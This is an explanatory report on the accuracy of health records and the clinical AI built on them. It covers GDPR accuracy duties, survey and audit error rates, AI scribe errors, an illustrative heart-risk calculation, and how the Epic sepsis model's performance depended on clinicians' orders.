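# Accuracy of automated health profiles and the harm of decisions based on wrong or outdated data

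## What is an automated health profile, and in what ways can it be wrong?

An automated health profile is a score, label or summary about a person's health that software produces from data about them. Hospitals and general practices use these profiles to estimate who is likely to have a heart attack, catch dangerous combinations of medicines, condense long medical histories and choose whom to invite for a check-up. The software, called clinical AI, ranges from simple risk formulas to large language models, which generate text.

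Most of these profiles start from the patient's health record, so if the record is wrong, the profile can be wrong too, even when the software works as designed. In the European Union, Article 5(1)(d) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be "accurate and, where necessary, kept up to date".

### The health record and who writes it

A health record is the stored information about one patient's care. It has several parts, and different people write them for different reasons.

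Clinicians write the free-text notes during or after a consultation. In some practices, an AI scribe, software that listens to the consultation, now produces the first draft. Notes can include doubt and context ("possible angina", "mother had breast cancer") that the rest of the record mostly cannot. Diagnosis codes reduce a condition to an entry from a standard vocabulary so that software can find and count it. In general practice, the clinician usually picks the code. In many hospitals, trained coders assign it from the notes after discharge, often for payment or statistics.

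The problem list should give a short, current account of the patient's conditions. It goes back to the physician Lawrence Weed, who in the 1960s proposed organising the whole record around it. Many people can add to the list, and it is often unclear who has to maintain it. *Current state of electronic problems lists in primary care* (Nair, Bekker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 103 studies and found that some assign this duty to the family doctor, some to the care team and some to a "most responsible provider". In 2011, *Clinician attitudes toward and use of electronic problem lists* had already found that none of the participating hospitals or clinics had a formal policy on who should maintain the list.

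Prescribers write most of the medication list, and pharmacists record what they dispense. What the patient actually takes may differ from both, and often only the patient knows. The allergy list comes from whichever clinician asked, usually based on what the patient said. Laboratories supply test results, many directly from the analyser, and radiologists write the reports on scans.

EU law now lists these parts in the annexes to the European Health Data Space Regulation. EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2022)197* (2025) gives eighteen items for a patient summary, including allergies, medical history in text, data that the patient provides, and "current, resolved, closed or inactive problems". Prescriptions, dispensations, test results and discharge reports are separate categories.

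### What makes it a profile

Article 4(4) of the GDPR defines profiling as "any form of automated processing of personal data" that uses the data "to evaluate certain personal aspects relating to a natural person". These aspects include health, work performance, economic situation and location. *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), from the Article 29 Working Party, which then brought together the EU's data protection authorities, divides the definition into three elements: the processing is automated, it uses personal data, and it aims to evaluate something about a person. Processing that involves some human input can still be profiling. Sorting customers by age to get a statistical overview is not profiling, because nobody draws a conclusion about an individual.

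Three examples show how different health profiles can be.

A heart-disease risk score starts from recorded facts such as age, sex, smoking, blood pressure and cholesterol. A formula gives each fact a weight that its developers estimated from the histories of many earlier patients. It then turns the total into a probability of developing heart disease, such as 12% over the next ten years.

A drug-interaction alert relies on a table of known dangerous combinations rather than statistics about the patient. When a doctor prescribes a medicine, the software pairs it with each drug on the patient's medication list and displays a warning if any pair is in the table. If no warning appears, a busy prescriber may well assume that the combination is safe.

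A machine-written summary is prose that a language model generates from years of notes, letters and results. Not every such summary clearly counts as profiling in law. The Working Party pointed out that an older Council of Europe definition excludes processing without inference, and that the GDPR's definition is not identical to it. So the test is whether the processing evaluates something about the patient. Picking out which of a patient's conditions matter today probably meets that test, but printing the last five blood results in date order probably does not.

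A profile is new information worked out from existing data. The Working Party called such information inferred data, and distinguished it from data that people provide and data that somebody observes about them. Inferred data can concern health even when the original data do not. The Working Party's example combines records of a person's food shopping with data on the quality and energy content of the foods. Article 4(15) of the regulation (in *CHAPTER I*, published by Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD) defines data concerning health as personal data related to physical or mental health "which reveal information about his or her health status". A supermarket could therefore become the controller of health data (the body that decides why and how personal data are used) without asking a customer about illness.

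### Three places where the error can sit

An automated health profile can be wrong, first, because the recorded data are wrong. For example, if a man gave up smoking long ago but his record still lists him as a smoker, even a good formula will give his doctor too high a probability of heart disease.

A profile can also be wrong when the record it is based on is right. In its guidance on the risks of AI systems, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which oversees the EU's own institutions, gave the example of a healthcare system developed mainly with data from urban hospitals. Such a system may perform worse in rural areas, where patients and their conditions differ. Language models can also produce statements that were neither in their training data nor in the material a user gave them, so a summary may contain a diagnosis that nobody made. The EDPS noted that good training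 data does not prevent such errors.

Finally, a decision can be wrong even when the data and the profile are both sound. The EDPS described a diagnostic tool that gives the probability of a disease as a number between 0 and 1. A clinician who reads 0.8 as "has the disease" and 0.2 as "does not have it" has misunderstood a correct output. If the tool's probabilities are reliable, one in five patients with a score of 0.2 has the disease.

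Keeping the three apart matters because the remedies differ. Correcting the smoking entry won't fix a badly fitted formula, and neither correction will stop a doctor from misreading the result. The Working Party likewise treated profiles and automated decisions as separate but often overlapping. A speeding fine that rests only on a camera image is an automated decision without a profile. A screening invitation that a system sends to everyone who turns fifty is presumably one too. If the system invites only those with a high risk score, the decision rests on a profile. If a nurse goes through the scores and chooses whom to invite, there is a profile but no solely automated decision.

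An error in a profile can also enter the patient's record, because once somebody saves the profile there, the next program reads it as recorded data. Nair and colleagues include a study in which an algorithm derived a problem list from the patient's medicines in an emergency department. It caught more of the patients' conditions than the attending physicians did, but it was less specific, meaning more prone to false alarms, for conditions that doctors treat in varied ways, such as high blood pressure and heart failure. If software adds "high blood pressure" to the list because the patient takes a tablet that also has other uses, a later reader cannot tell this from a doctor's diagnosis unless the entry includes its provenance, the record of where it came from, who or what made it, and when.

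### Five faults in the data

Recorded data can be faulty in at least five ways.

1. False data were never true of the patient. A clerk picks the code for type 1 diabetes when the patient has type 2.
2. Outdated data were true at the time of recording and no longer are. A pregnancy from two years ago still stands as current.
3. Missing data are facts that the record lacks, or lacks in the place where the software looks. A patient had a severe reaction to penicillin, and the allergy list is empty.
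4. Data belonging to another patient are true of somebody, but not of this person. A laboratory files a potassium result under a namesake.
5. Data can be true but misleading in a new use. A nurse correctly measures a very high blood pressure in a man with a broken leg, and a risk formula later treats the reading as his normal one.

Outdated entries remain partly because staff don't remove entries as routinely as they add them. Nair and colleagues reviewed a study of children's trauma care in which staff mostly added problems, seldom marked them as resolved and rarely deleted any. Another study in their review, with data on some 892,000 American primary care patients, found that diagnoses stayed on the problem list far longer than such conditions normally last.

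Missing data are harder to define, because a person may understand information that a program cannot use. The same review covers a health system that set out to clean up 242,330 free-text allergy entries and found that staff had typed a single substance in hundreds of variants and misspellings. A nurse who reads "penicilin" understands it at once, but an alert that matches only coded entries gives no warning. A similar problem arises when a doctor describes a condition in the notes but never adds it to the problem list.

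The fifth fault is the hardest to find by checking entries one at a time, because each entry is correct. It also shows why accuracy is difficult to define in general terms. In *Why accuracy needs further exploration in data protection*, the legal scholar Biasin notes that the GDPR does not define accuracy, and reports the scholar Dimitrova's view that data need to be accurate enough for the specified purpose. On that view, the same blood pressure reading was accurate enough for the emergency team but is not accurate enough for a ten-year forecast. The working test in the EDPS guidance leads to a similar result, since it covers data that are "incorrect or misleading as to any matter of fact".

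### Data accuracy and statistical accuracy

In AI, "accuracy" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Data accuracy is whether the data about a person are correct and current enough for their purpose, while statistical accuracy is how often a model's outputs are right across many people. The EDPS distinguishes the two, as does *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023), guidance from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). The ICO is reviewing this guidance after a change in British law in 2025.

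Accurate data does not guarantee an accurate model, or the reverse. A model that is right for 95% of patients can still be given a false fact about one of them, and its overall accuracy does not protect that patient. A hospital could also verify every entry by hand and then run the data through a formula that suits its patients badly.

The 95% figure can also be misleading. Suppose that 50 patients in 1,000 have a disease. A program that labels everybody healthy is right about 950 patients, so its statistical accuracy is 95%, but it finds none of the sick ones. The ICO makes the same point with a spam filter. Two other measures are more informative. Precision is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, and recall is the share of patients with the disease whom the program flags. If a better program flags 40 people and is right about 30, its precision is 75% and its recall is 60%.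 Its overall accuracy is 97%, only two points higher than the first program's. Whether precision or recall matters more depends on whether a false alarm or a missed case does more harm.

All such figures come from comparing a model's output with test data in which the right answer is supposedly known. If those answers are diagnosis codes from the same faulty records, a high figure may show only that the model's output matches those records. The figures can also become outdated. The ICO warns that a model that performed well on last year's population may do worse when the population or its behaviour changes, so a model can go out of date even if every entry it receives is current.

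Machine-written summaries have to meet both standards. Fox Rothschild's *The United Kingdom’s Information Commissioner’s Office has issued guidance* (2024), a law firm's report, describes an ICO example of a model that summarises customer complaints. The summary has to reflect the underlying documents well (statistical accuracy) and contain correct information about the customer (data accuracy). Similarly, if medical notes contain a mistaken diagnosis of epilepsy, a summary that repeats it faithfully has statistical accuracy but lacks data accuracy.

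A prediction is not false merely because events turn out otherwise. If a man with an estimated 12% risk of a heart attack has one, that does not show the estimate was wrong. The ICO therefore does not require every inference to be correct, but it wants organisations to label such outputs as statistically informed guesses, record their provenance, and add a note if it becomes clear that an inference rested on inaccurate data. Biasin reports that legal scholars disagree about how far the legal duty of accuracy applies to predictions and medical opinions.

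### Accuracy at four stages

In its guidelines on profiling (WP251, revised in February 2018), the Working Party of EU data protection authorities advised controllers to consider accuracy when they collect data, analyse them, build a profile of an individual, and apply the profile in a decision that affects that individual. An organisation that checks its data only once, on entry, covers only the first of these four stages. Collection corresponds to the recorded data, analysis and building to the profile, and application to the decision.

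The Working Party also warned in its guidelines that decisions may rest on outdated data or on a misreading of data from elsewhere, and that inaccuracies may lead to inappropriate predictions or statements about, for example, someone's health. It wrote that if the data are inaccurate, "any resultant decision or profile will be flawed", which is too strong if taken literally, because a wrong telephone number has no effect on a drug-interaction alert. It added that even correct raw data may be unrepresentative, and that the analysis may contain hidden bias.

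They advised that controllers need robust measures to keep verifying that data they re-use or obtain indirectly are accurate and up to date. Clinical AI ordinarily relies on such data, because clinicians mostly wrote the entries to treat a patient or justify a bill, not for use in a formula.

The guidelines are advice, not legislation, but they remain the authorities' common position. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which replaced the Working Party in 2018, endorsed them at its first plenary meeting, according to the EDPB's *Automated decision-making and profiling* page. The EDPB's *Work Programme 2026–2027* (2026) includes an update of the Working Party's guidelines on fines and new joint guidelines on how the GDPR and the EU's AI Act interact, but no revision of WP251.

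## How often are health records wrong or out of date?

Published figures for errors in health records range from about one patient in eight to 98% of records. Much of that spread comes from differences in what researchers counted and how. Some ask patients which mistakes they have seen. Others check whether records contain what they should, or compare the notes with recordings of consultations.

### What patients notice

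In March 2025 Healthwatch England, the statutory body that represents users of the National Health Service (NHS), commissioned an online survey of a representative sample of 1,800 adults. Healthwatch's *The extent and impact of inaccurate NHS patient records* (2025) reports that 23% had noticed inaccurate or missing details in their medical records. The percentages for particular faults are shares of that group, about 414 people. The right-hand column converts them into rough shares of everyone surveyed.

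| What people reported | Of those who had noticed an error | Of all adults surveyed |
|---|---|---|
| A diagnosed condition is missing | 29% | about 7% |
| Other important history is missing | 29% | about 7% |
| Personal details are wrong | 26% | about 6% |
| Everything before a certain date is missing | 19% | about 4% |
| Medication details are wrong | 16% | about 4% |
| The record lists a condition the person does not have | 9% | about 2% |
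| The record lists treatment the person never had | 9% | about 2% |

Of those who had noticed an error, 12% (about 50 people) said they had been refused treatment because of wrong or missing information, and 10% said they had received incorrect or inappropriate medication. Another 17% said the errors had not affected them. These figures come from people's own accounts, which nobody checked against the records.

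Some details that seem to be missing may be in the record but not visible to the patient. Many people see their record through the NHS App, which shows a summary of what their general practice holds, usually going back only to November 2023. An operation in 2015 may therefore be in the practice's record but not appear in the app. The app's limits do not explain false entries as easily.

*Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care* (Bell, Delbanco and colleagues, 2020) reports the largest survey of this kind, conducted in 2017 among patients of three US health systems that let people read their doctors' visit notes online. Of the 136,815 patients invited, 21.7% responded, and the analysis covered 22,889 respondents who had read at least one note in the past year. Of these, 21.1% had found something they thought was a mistake, not counting spelling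 and typing errors. About two in five of those people, or 9% of all the note readers, called the worst mistake somewhat or very serious.

The 21% and 23% figures measure different things, so their similarity is not confirmation of either. Bell and colleagues asked only people who had read their notes, while Healthwatch's 1,800 adults presumably included many who had never opened their record and so could not have noticed anything wrong with it.

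Patients who had read more notes were also more likely to report a mistake (27% of those who had read four or more, against 10% of those who had read only one). People who worked in health care found mistakes more often than others did (31% against 19%), although their notes are unlikely to contain more errors. The youngest adults were the most likely to have noticed an error in the English survey and the least likely in the American one. The error rates in patient surveys therefore depend as much on who looks, and who can recognise an error, as on the records themselves.

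These surveys can also overestimate how common errors are, because people who have found a mistake may be more willing to respond. *Assessment of Patients’ Ability to Review Electronic Health Record Information*, in which 26 of 210 patients (12.4%) identified errors, notes that some reports are disagreements with a clinician rather than errors. In *Patients’ Willingness and Ability to Identify and Respond to Errors*, 79 of 445 portal users (17.8%) had noticed errors, but these included wrong appointment details, which would not affect a risk score.

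Mental health patients report errors and omissions in their records more often than other patients do. In a Swedish national survey, *Errors, Omissions, and Offenses in the Health Record of Mental Health Care*, half of 3,131 mental health patients had found an error in their record, and about a third had found an omission. About four in ten of those who found an error or omission did nothing about it.

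### Medicines, diagnoses, allergies and mixed-up records

Patients are a good source of information about errors in their medication records, because they know what they take. In the American survey, 356 people described a very serious mistake in enough detail to classify, and 50 of these mistakes concerned medicines or allergies. One was a tenfold error in an infusion dose.

However, a count of medication discrepancies is a poor measure of danger, because it gives a vitamin tablet that nobody entered the same weight as a missing blood thinner. Counts of documentation errors have a similar problem. *Medical errors in primary care clinics*, an older Malaysian audit of 1,753 records, found at least one documentation error in 98% of them. The main errors were a missing or inadequate history, physical examination or diagnosis, each in between 40% and just over 50% of records. These gaps matter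 to the next person who reads the record, but they do not mean that 98% of the records contained a false statement, let alone that 98% of the patients were at risk.

Healthwatch's respondents reported a diagnosis missing from their records about three times as often as a false one. The mix may be different among the most serious mistakes. Of the 356 very serious errors that Bell and colleagues classified, 98 were about a diagnosis, the largest category. One patient's notes mentioned lung cancer, but the patient had never had it and had instead had a collapsed lung in 1976.

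Diagnoses that stay on the list too long, as in the American data that Nair and colleagues reviewed, are harder to count by asking patients. Someone who sees an old condition in the record may not think of it as an error, since it was once true. Some patients do notice, such as one person in the American survey who had been sober for six years and was still recorded as a social drinker. Neither Healthwatch nor Bell and colleagues counted outdated entries separately, so their surveys cannot show how many of the errors were outdated and how many were never true.

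Most people whose record lists a penicillin allergy tolerate the drug when a specialist tests them. Some were never allergic, perhaps because a childhood rash had another cause, and others have lost the allergy over the years. Patient surveys hardly help to find these errors, because the patient usually believes the record too and has no reason to report it. Patients can more easily spot an allergy that is missing from their record. One respondent found, before an operation, that the notes left out an allergy that had once caused anaphylaxis, a life-threatening reaction.

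Copied text makes old errors look new. Clinicians can paste an earlier note into today's, and templates can insert text automatically. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation in the U.S* (Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues, 2024) describes templates at the US Department of Veterans Affairs that insert stored lists of problems, medicines and allergies, or standard wording for a physical examination. If the clinician does not check the inserted text, an entry from years ago appears under today's date.

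Errors can spread between services in the same way. In focus groups with 18 NHS patients and carers, reported in *Patient and caregiver perceptions of electronic health records interoperability in the NHS* (Li, Lounsbury and colleagues, 2024), a participant described a relative whom a hospital had wrongly diagnosed with dementia. On later admissions, staff attributed other symptoms to the dementia. Copying also makes errors harder to count, because a false diagnosis repeated in ten notes is one error if a study counts facts but ten if it counts notes.

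Records can also merge two people's data into one file or split one person's data between duplicate files. Healthwatch heard from patients who had found somebody else's information in their record, in some cases that of a relative with the same name. Of the 356 very serious mistakes in the American survey, 23 were notes about the wrong patient. That is about one in every thousand note readers, a minimum because it excludes anyone who thought the mix-up less serious or did not describe it. Patients probably miss duplicates more often, because each file can look correct on its own.

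### What recordings reveal about clinicians' notes

Auditors check records against a reference standard, which they treat as the truth. If that standard is another part of the record, they can't detect anything that nobody wrote down. An older systematic review, *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?*, included a study that compared records with audio recordings. The records showed only 31% of the smoking advice and 29% of the alcohol counselling that had taken place, but 83% of the blood pressure measurements. They rarely showed advice that nobody had given.

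For *Lost in transcription*, Treloar, Ting and colleagues (2025) filmed 135 ward-round encounters with 78 surgical patients at two Australian hospitals. A senior clinician sorted the points discussed by importance, and the researchers then looked for each one in the interns' notes. Of 1,230 major points, 67.6% were recorded correctly, 4.1% were recorded incorrectly and 28.3% were omitted. One note recorded 100 ml of fluid from a tube as 600 ml. Another recorded that a patient "denies nausea or vomiting", although she had said she still felt nauseous.

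The best intern recorded 88.9% of the major points correctly and the worst 35.5%, and length of experience made no difference. Everyone knew about the camera, so ordinary notes may well be worse. However, a point missing from one note might be elsewhere in the record, and the researchers did not check whether any patient was harmed as a result.

Records from family doctors and outpatient clinics also contain errors. Weiner and colleagues compared the notes of 49 primary care visits with transcripts of the recordings. Nearly half the notes contained information that the reviewers expected to find in the transcript but could not, and they suspected that it came from templates. This information was not necessarily false, because a transcript does not show an examination that the doctor carried out in silence. Omissions were more common, with only 15 of the 49 notes covering all the physical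 health matters that the patient had raised.

Weiner and colleagues also describe an earlier study that dealt with this problem by sending actors with hidden recorders to 36 physicians, so the researchers knew exactly what the "patients" had said. In 105 visits, they counted 455 findings that the physicians had left out of their notes and 181 false findings in the notes, about four omissions and two false statements per visit.

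### Errors from AI scribes

AI scribes are spreading quickly among GPs (family doctors) in the UK. In August 2025, 141 of 1,003 GPs surveyed on a professional website used a scribe (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026, *Ambient AI in primary care*). In January 2026, 212 of 1,004 surveyed on the same website used AI to write notes during consultations (Blease, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues, 2026, *Generative artificial intelligence adoption and the future of the primary care profession*). Both surveys relied on volunteers and worded the question differently, so the rise is only approximate.

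Only the 141 users in the first survey answered questions about errors. Of these, 45 (32%) saw errors often or always, and 20 (14%) rated the errors they saw as significant to critical. The 14% is a share of scribe users, not of notes, and it cannot include errors that the GPs overlooked.

The GPs thought mistakes were most frequent when several people were in the room (38%), when the patient had a complex history (35%) and when the patient's first language was not English (31%). Laboratory evidence only partly supports this. *AI-Generated Clinical Summaries* tested one scribe on the same consultations in seven accents and found no significant difference in errors, although a speech sound disorder greatly reduced word recognition. Those recordings had one patient, one doctor and no interpreter. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated visits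 with 20 planted interpreter errors, and 11 of them appeared in one scribe's notes and 12 in the other's. A scribe can therefore record a conversation accurately and still put false information about the patient in the record.

Patients are poorly placed to say how often AI scribes introduce errors into their records. YouGov surveyed 4,039 adults in April 2026 for Healthwatch's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026). Nearly 90% of those with a recent appointment were not aware of a scribe being used. The poll measured attitudes, and 69% said they would feel more comfortable if the clinician committed to checking the text. Healthwatch says it is unclear whether scribes cause more or fewer inaccuracies than clinicians do.

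Healthwatch also collected individual cases of errors by AI scribes. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes a test result that read "null demyelination". The scribe dropped the word "null", and the patient was told of nerve damage that the test had not found. Another scribe recorded advice to continue Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. These cases, like the false diabetes entry in London involving a different kind of AI tool (Fortune, 2025), show that such errors happen and get past staff, but not how often.

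Controlled tests do have one. Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, played eight acted consultations to seven commercial scribes and compared each summary with a checked transcript. They distinguished three kinds of error:

- Omissions leave out something that came up, such as a patient getting up at night to urinate. They made up 83.8% of all errors.
- Factual errors contradict the conversation, such as one week of symptoms instead of one year. They made up 8.3%.
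- Inventions, often called hallucinations, have no basis in the conversation. One summary turned a non-smoker into a pipe smoker. They made up 7.8%.

Doctors then rated 18.8% of the inventions, 17.6% of the factual errors and 5.3% of the omissions as very relevant to care or worse. Omissions were so numerous that they still accounted for 60% of the severe errors. Every product made mistakes, but the typical number of omissions per consultation ranged from one for some scribes to six for others.

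Results from real consultations were less worrying. For *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) asked physicians at a Californian health system to assess AI-drafted notes from their own clinics in mid-2024. The physicians found omissions in 18% of the 356 drafts and invented information in 11.5%. In 19 drafts (5.3%), they found an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. One draft wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes. The physicians were volunteers who worked from memory, without a transcript, so they could easily have missed errors.

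The most detailed count so far also shows how much such figures depend on who or what does the counting. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. An AI model searched the notes for possible errors and set aside those it considered unimportant. The same model and one from a different family then tried to refute each of the rest, and a third model decided when they disagreed. At least one error remained after these checks in 31.3% of the notes. The largest group of errors concerned allergies and medicines. One note replaced ibuprofen with nifedipine, a blood pressure drug nobody had mentioned. Two of the three products also recorded physical examinations for consultations held by telephone.

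Fox and colleagues then reviewed a fifth of the notes again under a more lenient standard of proof. The share of suspected errors that the reviewer upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%, with the same model and evidence. The share of these notes containing an error was 28% under the strict standard and 97% under the lenient one. The strict count is probably too low, because two clinicians who checked samples judged all 13 rejected candidates to be real errors. They also upheld 32 of 33 confirmed errors. However, the strict count may overstate errors in ordinary use, because the scribes had no access to a patient record and often made up a name, sex or date. Without those errors, the rate falls to 24.8%.

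Error rates depend just as much on whether a study counts items or notes. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe with a camera got 46 of 2,160 items (2%) in simulated medication histories wrong. This rate can't be compared directly with the figure of one note in three, because a note contains many items, and a 2% error rate per item can leave a large share of notes with at least one mistake. Results are closer when studies use the same unit. Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4% of notes, not far from the 18% in California.

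### Scribes compared with clinicians

The Australian interns' notes left out 28% of major points, and 18% of the Californian software drafts had an omission. The first figure is a share of facts and the second a share of notes, so comparing them can't establish whether the software does better. A fair comparison needs human and software notes for the same consultation, and studies that include both disagree.

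Researchers from the US Veterans Health Administration gave recordings of five standardised visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians (UW Medicine, 2026). Raters who did not know which notes were AI-written scored the AI notes lower, by as much as 23 points on a 50-point scale (epocrates, *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care*, 2026). However, the clinicians were writing for a study and may have taken more care than they would in a busy clinic.

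*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of clinician and AI notes from real outpatient appointments. The clinicians' notes scored slightly higher for accuracy (4.83 against 4.67 out of 5), and the AI notes scored clearly higher for thoroughness (4.56 against 3.94). With so few pairs, the difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

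Both studies used versions of the same rating scale, which is not very dependable. Fox and colleagues cite a test in which two raters used it to score 220 emergency department notes, and their scores hardly correlated (0.07, where 1 would be perfect agreement). They also cite a study that counted inventions directly, in which raters found them in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. A scribe vendor's own staff wrote that study, so any bias would probably favour the software.

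Nearly all of these scribe figures describe drafts. The final record depends on the clinician who signs it, and clinicians differ widely in how much they edit. In the Californian pilot, the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another. Of the 960 notes for which the vendor supplied editing data, 143 (14.9%) went into the record unchanged.

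## How does a wrong or outdated entry change what clinical AI concludes?

Many wrong entries don't change what clinical AI concludes, but a few determine whether a patient gets treatment. The effect depends mainly on how much weight the software gives the entry, how close the patient is to a threshold, and whether other entries contain the same information.

### A worked example

The risk score below is invented for illustration. It estimates a patient's chance of developing heart disease in the next ten years from three recorded facts:

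log-odds = −3.0 + 0.02 × (systolic blood pressure − 120) + 0.7 if a current smoker + 0.8 if diabetic

Systolic pressure is the higher number in a blood pressure reading, in millimetres of mercury (mmHg). The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Many real risk formulas add up their parts on this scale, because any total then converts to a probability between 0 and 1:

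probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−log-odds))

Suppose a practice offers preventive treatment to everyone with a risk of 10% or more. One patient quit smoking years ago, does not have diabetes and has a blood pressure of 130 mmHg. His log-odds are −3.0 + 0.02 × 10 = −2.8, which is a risk of 5.7%, so the practice offers him nothing. If his record still lists him as a smoker, the formula adds 0.7 and his risk appears to be 10.9%. A false diabetes code has a similar effect. For a current smoker with high blood pressure, errors can instead make the risk appear lower than it is.

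| Patient | What the record contains | Log-odds | Risk | Treatment offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Former smoker, no diabetes, 130 mmHg | Correct entries | −2.8 | 5.7% | No |
| Former smoker, no diabetes, 130 mmHg | Outdated entry: "current smoker" | −2.1 | 10.9% | Yes |
| Former smoker, no diabetes, 130 mmHg | False diabetes code | −2.0 | 11.9% | Yes |
| Current smoker, no diabetes, 160 mmHg | Correct entries | −1.5 | 18.2% | Yes |
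| Current smoker, no diabetes, 160 mmHg | Old reading of 120 mmHg; smoking left blank and read as "no" | −3.0 | 4.7% | No |

Either fault in the current smoker's record would be enough to keep him from getting the offer. His risk comes out at 9.1% with only the old reading and just under 10% with only the blank.

A false smoking entry always doubles the odds, but it doesn't always change the decision. For someone who has never smoked and has a blood pressure of 120, it raises the calculated risk from 4.7% to 9.1%, and the practice still doesn't offer treatment. For a non-smoker with diabetes and a blood pressure of 170, it raises the risk from 23.1% to 37.8%, but the practice would have offered treatment anyway. The decision changes only for people whose true risk is between about 5.2% and 10%. Error rates in health records are therefore not a direct measure of how many decisions are wrong.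 A practice could have many wrong smoking entries and few wrong offers if most of its patients are far from the 10% threshold.

### Why rare coding errors matter

A diagnosis code can be accurate for nearly everyone in a population and still be wrong for many of the people whose records contain it. Suppose that 5% of a population has a disease, and that the code is recorded for 90% of them and, by mistake, for 1% of everyone else. Among 10,000 people, 450 of the 500 with the disease have the code, and so do 95 of the 9,500 without it. Software that selects patients by this code flags 545 people, about one in six of whom do not have the disease, even though the presence or absence of the code is correct for more than 98% of the population.

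When a disease is rarer, a larger share of the people flagged with it do not have it. If only 1% of people have the disease and the error rates stay the same, 90 people have the code correctly and 99 have it by mistake, so more than half of those flagged do not have the disease. Missed cases are also hard to find. In the original example, 50 of the 9,455 people without the code have the disease, and the missing code does not distinguish them from the rest.

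### Old values and blanks

A formula needs a value for each item it uses, but records have gaps, which software often fills by carrying the last value forward. If a nurse records a patient's blood pressure at two o'clock and again at five, the software uses the two o'clock reading for three and four o'clock. This works as long as the patient's condition is stable. If the pressure drops at half past two, the software keeps using a normal value until somebody measures it again. In general practice, the same method can carry a reading forward for years, as with the smoker whose last recorded pressure was 120.

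*Event Prediction Model Considering Time and Input Error Using Electronic Medical Records*, an older intensive-care study, tested the effect of delay by replacing vital signs with earlier readings. All the models still performed well. The researchers suggested that the old values may not have differed much from those they replaced. The result therefore applies to delays short enough for vital signs to stay roughly the same, and is little reassurance that a model would perform well with a three-year-old reading.

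Software can also treat a missing entry as a normal one. Many datasets store each diagnosis as 1 for present and 0 for absent. A 0 may mean that a doctor ruled out the condition, but it may also mean that nobody asked, that the diagnosis is only in the free-text notes, or that another hospital made it and never passed it on. In a score like the invented one, where each condition adds to the risk, reading a blank as "no" can only lower the result. People who have recently changed practice or rarely see a doctor will therefore tend to look healthier than they are. The Healthwatch survey suggests that errors in this direction may also be more common.

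Developers can avoid this by making "missing" a category of its own. A model can then learn, for example, that patients without a particular blood test tend to be healthier, because their doctors saw no reason to order it. This works only while blanks keep occurring for the same reason. If a failed data transfer empties the column, the model treats every patient as someone whose doctor saw no need for the test.

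### Entries that reflect what clinicians already suspect

A test order reflects what the doctor suspects as well as the patient's condition. This has caused problems for software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders blood cultures, a lactate test and perhaps antibiotics. The orders appear in the record at once, and the model's score rises. The rise counts as predicting sepsis before the patient met the formal criteria, even though the doctor already suspected it.

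The best-known case is the Epic Sepsis Model, which the American records company Epic Systems released in 2018 and hundreds of hospitals adopted. Its first version used antibiotics as a predictor. Researchers usually judge such models by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

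Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, use the sepsis model to show how much timing can change its AUROC. They draw on *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* by Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), which evaluated the same scores in three ways across 77,582 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. The AUROC was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, but 0.47 when the study excluded predictions made after the first sign that clinicians were planning treatment.

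| Predictions included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first order suggesting that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of sepsis hospitalisations, such an order came before the patient met the criteria. The model was therefore no better than chance at the stage when a warning would have been most useful.

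The drop reflects both the model's reliance on doctors' orders and the smaller amount of information available about a patient early in a hospital stay. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used no orders, only vital signs, nursing scores, personal details and past visits. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model lost 0.15 and the simple one 0.09, so part of the difference probably comes from the orders. There were earlier signs of the problem in *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (2019), where the score reached the alert threshold a median of seven hours after staff had drawn the first blood sample for a lactate test.

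An order for a lactate test is an accurate entry, but it misleads when used as an input to software meant to alert the doctor who placed the order. It may also be missing where help is most needed. Yang, Jiao and colleagues point out that a model that depends on such clues may lack them in hospitals where staff are slower to suspect sepsis or have fewer resources to test for it.

Epic has since replaced the model with one that seems largely free of this problem. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and fell slightly to between 0.80 and 0.90 when they counted only predictions made before the first relevant order. A doctor may suspect sepsis before ordering anything, so even this test can't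 prove that the model's prediction came before the doctor's suspicion.

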